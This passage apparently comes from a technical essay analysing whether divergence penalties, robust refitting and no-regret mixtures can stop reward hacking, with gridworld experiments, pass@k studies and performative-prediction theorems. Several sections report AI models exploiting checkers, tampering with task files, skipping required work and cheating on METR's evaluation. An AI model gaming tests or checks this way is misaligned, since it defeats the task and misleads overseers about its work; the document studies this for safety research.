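- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the true objective still favours diamonds.

The experiment compared three policies trained for each gridworld and each of ten seeds. The safe policy was trained in a version without the exploit and then frozen. The hacking policy was trained on the observed reward, and the oracle policy on the true reward. Each policy's penalised score was its observed return J minus λ times its divergence D from the safe policy. The experiment tested whether any positive λ ranked the oracle policy first.

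A suitable λ has to be large enough to put the hacking policy below the oracle policy and small enough to keep the oracle policy above the safe one. If the hacking policy has the highest observed return, such a λ exists exactly when

$$\frac{J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{oracle}}} \;>\; \frac{J_{\text{hacking}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{hacking}}}$$

The oracle policy must gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the oracle policy earns 12 at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 2. Then λ would have to be below 2 for the oracle policy to beat the safe policy and above 8 for it to beat the hacking policy, so no λ works.

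The next table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable λ existed. The policies came from learned estimates of each action's value. Soft-Q policies choose higher-valued actions more often, while ε-greedy policies choose a random action with 5% probability and the highest-valued action otherwise.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
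|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft-Q, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the 16 entries are zero, and KL and χ² mostly fail in the same places. Even the positive entries may overstate how practical the penalty is, because the suitable λ can differ between seeds.

Density ratios don't distinguish excellent new outputs from exploits. Suppose the two-group example also had a group C of excellent new outputs, as rare as the exploits in B. Moving 1% of the probability to C instead of B gives the same TV, KL and χ². Only the proxy's score can then distinguish the two groups, and that score is too high for B.

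The test compares only three policies, whereas training can search over all policies. A policy between the safe and oracle ones might have a better penalised score than any of the three and still improve the true reward. The zeros therefore don't prove that training with an occupancy penalty would fail.

Different reference policies probably explain much of the contrast with the tomato results of Laidlaw and colleagues. They trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement. A policy can improve on that by making fewer random moves in familiar states, and a penalty on unfamiliar states does little to prevent this. The safe policy in the feasibility test had never trained in the full environment, and the oracle policy may have needed to behave quite differently from it.

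Opryshko and colleagues filter the training data instead of penalising divergence. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the agent simulates further training with and without that observation. It keeps the observation only if, by its current estimate of returns, the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the policy trained without it. This method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks.

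The method needs initial data without exploits, and it cannot reject an exploit that the agent already estimates to be valuable. The simpler approach of fitting the reward model to the initial data and then freezing it also matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, the frozen model's errors led to reward hacking.

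## Whether training reaches new outputs or amplifies rare ones

The penalties in those experiments depend on how often the reference policy already produced the new policy's outputs. KL and χ² can rank shifts if training makes rare exploits common, but not if it produces exploits to which the reference policy assigned zero probability, because both are then infinite.

A softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, so training can't strictly expand a language model's support. The open question is how probable the new outputs were before training. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. These studies count correct solutions, not exploits, but training favours both because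 both earn reward.

### Pass@k before and after training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability s, the chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.01, this chance is 1% for one response and 92% for 256.

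To estimate pass@k with less noise, they draw n responses per problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random k of the n responses include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

In one experiment, training the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256 from 67.2% to 64.3%. On held-out problems from the same source, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

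Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@k at large k if it makes some problems much easier and others harder. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not.

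They also found, in a test on only two problems, that the base model assigned the trained model's responses a high average probability per token. A high probability per token doesn't make a particular response likely. At an average of 1/1.2 per token, a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, so we wouldn't expect to sample it twice. Pass@k avoids this difficulty by counting all correct responses to a problem as one group, as P(B) does in the two-group example.

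### What no successes in 8,192 attempts means

A model may still have a positive success rate on a problem it never solves in k attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that zero successes in 8,192 independent attempts put the rate below 0.037% with 95% confidence.

This uncertainty affects some divergences much more than others. Suppose the base model fails in all 8,192 attempts and the trained model succeeds half the time. If we distinguish only success from failure, TV is between 0.4996 and 0.5 at the same confidence level. KL(Q‖P) is at least 3.3 and χ²(Q‖P) at least 680, but the sample puts no upper limit on either.

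Sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues trained at temperature 1.0 but tested at 0.6, and the lower temperature widens the gaps between token probabilities. A token 1,000 times less likely than the most probable one becomes 100,000 times less likely. They also tested with a top-p of 0.95, which can reduce such a token's probability to exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances by a checker can also affect the results when a model gets many attempts. If a checker wrongly accepts one response in 10,000, a model that cannot solve a problem still has a 56% chance of passing at least once in 8,192 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25 hard grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one response reached the answer by sound reasoning.

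### The ProRL models

The main evidence for the opposing view comes from ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement-learning runs. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported that the model learned to solve new problems in some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued in others. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy, so the final policy can move further from the original than a fixed reference would allow.

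Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared two ProRL models with their common starting model, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model and the starting model both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

Chance accounts for some of these differences. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of two independent sets of 4,096 attempts will contain a solution. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is good evidence of a net loss.

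With more attempts, the starting model also solved some problems that only the trained model had seemed able to solve. On one set of dice problems, the starting model solved none with four attempts each, while a ProRL model solved 82%. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved them all. But on a task called boxnet, the ProRL model still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

Optimising against a KL penalty doesn't have to cause the net loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact maximiser multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k can't fall. Actual training samples only some of the possible responses and uses one set of weights for all problems, which probably explains why it can lose solutions.

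### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new. The paper attributes the fall to overtraining, which could hide gains on other problems. In an experiment that tracked only the problems the base model had initially failed to solve, some became solvable during training.

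Resampling would produce part of this result even without training. If a model solves a problem in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts. If it does, it still has a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. But the same paper reports that pass@256 rose above the base model's when training used only groups of eight attempts with no success. Training on groups with more successes could lower pass@256.

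Training can make an output more likely without ever sampling it, because rewarding one response changes the probabilities of others. An output can be rewarded directly only if it is sampled, and a rare output may never be. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues drew about 460,000 responses, so an output whose probability stayed at one in a million had only a 37% chance of appearing even once.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models acquire new abilities by combining simpler skills they can already practise. Suppose a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so the whole solution succeeds one time in 100,000. If practice on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 59% of the time, although training may never have sampled it. Comparing the success and failure rates before and after practice, TV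 is 0.59, KL is 6.1 and χ² is about 35,000. An exploit that combines several ordinary skills could become common in the same way.

Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose measured role in reasoning rose from near zero during training, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that training mostly strengthens patterns dominant early on. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found changes in the final output distribution but not in the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

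TV, KL and χ² depend only on output probabilities, so these results matter less for choosing a distance than for theories of reasoning. A new internal feature may produce answers that the old model already gave occasionally. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* suggests that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task, so some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of tasks.

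Before training, a few thousand attempts were enough to find a correct answer to most of the problems Wu and colleagues tested, so one can estimate χ² for the split between success and failure on those problems. For the 48 new successes, sampling gives only a lower limit on χ², and the true value could be far larger.

### Measured exploit rates

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures exploits directly. In its training environment, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also tamper with the files that define and check the task. The training reward depends on those files. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle to distinguish solutions from exploits.

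Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the checker. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions happened to contain exploits. These models still had exploit rates near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a rate of 85% when sampled at temperature 1.

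When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The two fine-tuning data sets differ by only 0.012 in TV, but the final policies differ by about 0.85. Both runs used the same proxy, so bounding the policy's response to a change of proxy would not limit this difference. The difference comes from the starting policy, which the distribution map D(θ) holds fixed.

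"Near zero" is also too vague to calculate χ² from. If the initial rate was 0.1%, the rise to 85% gives a χ² of about 720 and a KL of 5.4. If it was 0.01%, χ² is about 7,200 and KL is 7.4. TV is 0.85 in both cases.

Khalifa and colleagues give more usable starting rates for HumanEval, a set of programming problems they did not use in training. An automated monitor flagged solutions tailored to the visible tests. The rates are the flagged solutions as a share of those that passed the visible tests, not of all outputs.

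*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that required software tools, and recorded shortcuts such as skipping required work or tampering with the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share the same pretraining, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on example answers. They are therefore sibling models, not two stages of one training run.

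The table treats each case as a split between exploits and everything else, with P as the first distribution and Q as the second.

| Comparison | First rate | Second rate | TV | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before and after both training stages | 4% | 41% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after both training stages | 3% | 38% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
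| Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning only | 3% | 17% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.6% | 13.9% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 3.0 |

The last two rows have almost the same TV, but χ² is more than four times as large for the DeepSeek models because exploits were rarer in the first distribution. The order of the first two rows means little because rounding alone allows the 3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which puts χ² between 3.5 and 5.2.

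All these values are lower bounds on the divergences between the full distributions, because merging outputs into two groups can hide differences within a group but can't create any. Three of the four χ² values still exceed 1, the upper limit for the neural-network guarantee of Mofakhami and colleagues, so that guarantee would not cover a refitting loop in which a change of proxy caused a shift that large.

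χ² is especially uncertain when exploits are rare. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%. Over that range, with R1-Zero's rate held at 13.9%, TV varies from 0.11 to 0.14, KL from 0.13 to 0.56, and χ² from 0.5 to 19. The 0.6% estimate for V3 is also hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. Each family of tasks has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of that family's steps, yet the paper gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%.

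In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks but took them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but exploit rates rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. A count of zero on one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a policy won't produce exploits on another.

Importance sampling could help estimate the probability of outputs too rare to count. An experimenter samples from a modified distribution that produces exploits more often, then weights each sample by its density ratio to estimate the original probability. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried this during training by starting the model's responses with reasoning that tends to lead to exploits. Early in training, when exploits were rarest, the method underestimated their frequency by orders of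 magnitude. In the two-group example, an estimate of P(B) 100 times too low would make χ² appear about 100 times too large.

### One set of outputs, three scores

Even exact frequencies do not determine how much an exploit should count. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

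METR's estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, which is its standard practice. The estimate was over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded attempts that involved cheating. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which suggests that the cheating was concentrated where it could affect the estimate most.

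The model's outputs are the same whether METR counts cheating as failure or success. TV, KL, χ² and W1 between the two output distributions are therefore all zero, even though METR's estimate changes by a factor of more than 20. If each data point includes a pass or fail label, relabelling every exploit from fail to pass gives a TV equal to the share of outputs that are exploits. KL and χ² become infinite, because exploits with a pass label had zero probability before the relabelling.

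Scoring matters in the same way when developers refit a reward model, because how raters judge an exploit determines whether the refit lowers or raises its score.

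## Convergence guarantees that replace or drop the sensitivity bound

A sensitivity bound limits how much the policy will respond to the next refit, but measured exploit rates give developers little evidence for choosing its value. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. Robust refitting prepares the proxy for data that differ somewhat from those observed. The other approach deploys proxies drawn at random from a collection instead of looking for one stable proxy, and needs no bound on the policy's response.

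### Which outputs a robust refit can consider

Robust refitting minimises the largest expected loss over all distributions within some radius of the observed data, instead of the expected loss on those data. The choice of distance therefore determines which shifts the new proxy is fitted to handle.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 different outputs from the old policy in the two-group example, none of them an exploit. Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each output probability 1/2,000. If Q gives any probability to an exploit, KL(Q‖P̂) and χ²(Q‖P̂) are infinite, so no ball of finite radius around P̂ contains Q. A KL ball of radius log 2,000 (about 7.6) and a χ² ball of radius 1,999 each contain every reweighting of the 2,000 outputs, so enlarging them further adds no new distributions.

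A Wasserstein ball can contain policies that exploit. Moving 1% of the probability to group B shifts the distribution by a W1 distance of 0.01R, so a W1 ball of that radius includes a policy that exploits 1% of the time. Under normalised edit distance, a ball of radius 0.001 includes a policy that writes only the one-character exploit. A TV ball of radius 0.01 allows 1% of the probability to move to any outputs, but the worst case then depends on the largest loss any output could have.

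The order of the arguments matters here too. If Q mixes 99% P̂ with 1% exploits, KL(P̂‖Q) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so a small ball around P̂ in this direction includes distributions that produce new outputs.

### What the robust methods assume

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, use KL(Q‖P) but centre their sets on a model of the distribution map instead of on a sample. For each proxy θ, the set contains every distribution within KL radius r of the modelled distribution P. The largest expected loss in the set is

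$$\inf_{\tau>0}\;\Big\{\tau\,\log \mathbb{E}_{P}\exp\!\big(\ell(z;\theta)/\tau\big) + \tau r\Big\}$$

An output with zero probability under the model does not affect this average, however large its loss, but a rare output can affect it greatly. In the two-group example, suppose exploits have a loss of 1,000 and everything else has a loss of 0. If the model gives exploits a probability of one in a million, the ordinary expected loss is 0.001, but the worst case at r = 0.082 is about 10. If the loss is heavy-tailed under P, as in the Pareto example, the worst case is infinite for every positive r.

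Xue and Sun prove that if the true data for each proxy lie within the radius, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the true loss. This requires no bound on how quickly the data change with the proxy, but it does require one on the error in the modelled map, and developers would again have to know how common unseen exploits could become. They also seek the proxy with the lowest worst-case loss on the data it induces, so they don't prove that refitting converges.

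Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, do study refitting. Instead of fixing a radius, they charge a price λ for moving data. Their method replaces each data point z with the point ζ that maximises

$$\ell(\zeta;\theta_t) - \lambda\,\lVert \zeta - z\rVert^2$$

and then refits the proxy on the replacements. A larger λ keeps the replacements closer to the data.

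These replacements can be strictly new outputs, but the convergence theorem still assumes a W1 sensitivity of ε. Its condition can even be stricter than the original theorem's, because when λ is constant and the loss is linear in the data, the contraction factor is (εβ + β²/(2λ))/γ, compared with εβ/γ for ordinary refitting.

A small example shows that the extra term can matter. Suppose the loss is ½θ² − θz, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ puts all the data at −θ/2. Ordinary refitting halves θ and flips its sign each round, so it converges to 0. With λ = 1, the robust method moves the data from −θ/2 to −θ before refitting, so a loop that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. This happens because the method chooses the replacements against the old proxy. If it recomputed them while fitting the new one, each round would multiply θ by −1/3, and the loop would converge faster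 than ordinary refitting.

The method also handles isolated exploits poorly. In one simulation, λ is at least 30, so moving a point by a distance of 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by at least 30. A smaller λ would allow longer moves, but the theorem holds only if λ is large enough to outweigh any upward curvature of the loss in the data. A loss that jumps when a single character changes would require an enormous λ.

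Wang and colleagues test their method on credit scoring with applicants who change their features. After applicants responded, both the Wasserstein method and a KL-based one were more accurate than ordinary refitting at every positive sensitivity tested. Since the KL method also did better, the experiment doesn't show that allowing new outputs caused the improvement. The researchers also perturbed the training data, which would favour robust methods anyway.

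### When no single proxy is stable

Robust refitting is still a search for a single stable proxy, which may not exist. In the discontinuous example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when θ is at most ½ and 0 when θ is above ½. No proxy is stable in this example, and refitting under squared error alternates between 0 and 1.

If the map is continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, the original W1 theorem's conditions on the loss guarantee that a stable proxy exists, even when εβ/γ is above 1. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria in general games, and researchers know of no efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in it.

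The result holds even for the loss ½‖z − θ‖² and data that shift linearly with θ. For an accuracy of 0.001, hard cases exist with εβ/γ as low as about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, for any method that learns only from the results of refits, the number of refits needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases, so not every loop with a ratio above 1 is hard. With a single parameter and a continuous map, bisection finds a stable proxy quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for a given accuracy, is efficient when the ratio exceeds 1 by a small enough amount.

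### The no-regret theorem

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids both problems by letting the developers randomise. They draw a proxy θ from a mixture m, deploy it, and collect data from D(θ). The mixture is stable to within δ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim m}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim m}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta') + \delta$$

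The mixture's stability gap is the smallest δ such that no single proxy would have outperformed the mixture by more than δ on the data the mixture induced.

The theorem concerns online algorithms, which choose a proxy θ_t each round and then see a data point z_t. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single proxy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing θ_t. If z_t comes from D(θ_t) and the loss is bounded, the uniform mixture over θ_1, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret/T, on average over runs. This holds for every distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

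The proof takes any fixed competitor θ′ and compares two gaps.

1. The observed gap in round t is ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′). The true gap is the average of the same difference over D(θ_t).
2. The history fixes θ_t before z_t arrives, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). Given the history, the observed gap therefore equals the true gap on average.
3. Let V_t be the true gap minus the observed gap. Each V_t has mean zero given the past, so the running sum of the V_t is a martingale, and its expected value is zero.
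4. The observed gaps add up to at most the regret. The average true gap is therefore at most Regret/T in expectation, which is the claim.

The proof never compares D(θ_t) with D(θ_{t+1}), so it needs no distance between distributions.

In the alternating example, refitting on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm. Starting from 0, it gives 0, 1, ½, 2/3, ½, 3/5 and so on. (In the paper's printed formula, the proxies approach ½ from below, but the paper's rule gives the sequence above.) Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best single prediction in hindsight is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's stability gap is 0.19 after ten rounds and 0.003 after 1,000.

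Randomising alone isn't enough. Ordinary refitting alternates between two proxies, 0 and 1, and an equal mixture of them is wrong every time. Its loss is 1, compared with 0.25 for always predicting ½ on the same data.

### The bounds that remain

To use the theorem, developers need an algorithm with low regret. The next table gives the paper's rates, where M is the largest gradient norm over all data points and proxies, and "diameter" means the diameter of the set of allowed parameters.

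| Algorithm | Condition on the loss | Limit on the stability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on all data so far | γ-strongly convex | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| One gradient step per round | γ-strongly convex | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| One gradient step per round | Convex | 1.5 · M · diameter/√T |
| Online Newton step, with d parameters | α-exp-concave (covers squared and logistic loss) | 2(1/α + M · diameter) · d log T/T |

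Like the constants in the sensitivity theorems, M has to cover outputs nobody has produced, so an unseen output with an extreme gradient can raise M. With γ = 1 and M = 1, the first rate guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 340 rounds. If one possible exploit has a gradient of length 1,000, the same guarantee takes about 1.1 billion rounds.

The billion-round figure is pessimistic when exploits are rare. The standard proof for gradient descent depends on the squared gradients that actually occur. If exploits make up 1% of the draws and ordinary gradients have length 1, the average squared gradient is about 10,000 instead of a million, and about 8.5 million rounds are enough. But developers can't know in advance how often exploits will occur.

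These rates hold on average over runs, so the mixture from a particular run could be less stable. A second version of the theorem covers individual runs with high probability, but it adds a term proportional to B/√T, where B is the largest possible loss. For T = 10,000, even under favourable assumptions about the other factors, this term is about 0.09 when B = 1 and about 90 when B = 1,000.

Still, the no-regret theorem is less restrictive about these constants than the sensitivity theorems are. A larger M only slows convergence, whereas the original W1 theorem gives no guarantee once εβ/γ reaches 1.

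The reward model with fixed feature vectors of length 1 benefits most. With a penalty of ½‖θ‖² and weights limited to length 2, M is at most 4 for every response, seen or unseen. After 1,000 rounds, the stability gap is at most 0.063, whatever the policy does. With the KL weight that Wolf and colleagues used, the KL argument needed a penalty about 28,000 times as strong.

After the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran, the upper limit on the loss is 4.8. This is uninformative because a reward model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.69.

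Another version of the theorem covers data that depend on all earlier proxies, as when each round continues training the previous policy. It guarantees that no single proxy would have done much better, on average, over the sequence of data that occurred. But drawing old proxies at random afterwards would not recreate that sequence, so this version doesn't provide a mixture to deploy.

### Convexity and the number of deployments

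None of these rates covers a neural network whose loss is not convex in its parameters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that without convexity a stable mixture may not exist. Suppose a proxy θ lies between 0 and 1, deploying it puts all the data at θ, and its loss on a data point z is 1 − (z − θ)². Every deployed proxy has the maximum loss of 1. For any mixture, at least one of the fixed proxies 0 and 1 has a loss at least ¼ lower on the data the mixture produces. Randomising the choice of proxy doesn't help, because the data move to whichever proxy is drawn.

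For convex losses, the same paper reduces the number of deployments. After each deployment, the developers measure the average gradient and use it to discard part of the remaining parameter region. Once the region is small enough, they compute the mixture's weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments. The number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can use far fewer in the worst case when δ is below roughly 1/d.

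With 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.001, that is about 7,000 deployments, ignoring constants. For a reward model with many more parameters, the strongly convex rates in the table could require fewer deployments, since they don't depend on d. Either way, the developers would have to train thousands of policies.

Farina and Perdomo also show when the developers can replace the mixture with one proxy. If the W1 theorem's assumptions hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a proxy that is stable to the same accuracy. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary refitting can fail. But the result again requires a sensitivity bound and a choice of ground distance.

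### A stable mixture can keep producing exploits

As in the biased-coin example, a stable solution need not have the lowest expected loss on the data it induces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that in some cases it has the highest. For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, outcomes have mean 0 and variance 4 − 2θ², and the loss is squared error. Refitting always returns θ = 0, where the expected loss is 4. Every other θ has a lower expected loss on the data it induces, with a minimum of 3 at θ = −1 and θ = 1.

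A mixture can also be stable because it keeps producing exploits. Suppose a reward model gives an exploit a score θ between 0 and 1, honest answers always score ½, and the policy exploits whenever θ is above ½. Raters give the exploit 0, so each round with exploits adds θ² to the loss. Every round also adds 0.2(1 − θ)² to represent the model's tendency to score the exploit highly when the data don't contain it.

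1. If the latest data contain no exploits, refitting on them alone sets θ to 1, and the policy exploits.
2. If they do contain exploits, refitting sets θ to 1/6, and the policy stops.
3. Refitting on all the data so far settles near θ = ½, and the policy exploits in about 20% of rounds.

The mixture from the third procedure has a stability gap that approaches zero. Its average loss is 0.1, the lowest that any single score could achieve on the same data. Every mixture with a gap close to zero exploits about 20% of the time, because a lower exploit rate would make a score above ½ better in hindsight.

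If the developers instead fixed θ at exactly ½, the policy would never exploit and the loss would be 0.05. But that proxy isn't stable, because its data contain no exploits and so the next refit would raise the score to 1.
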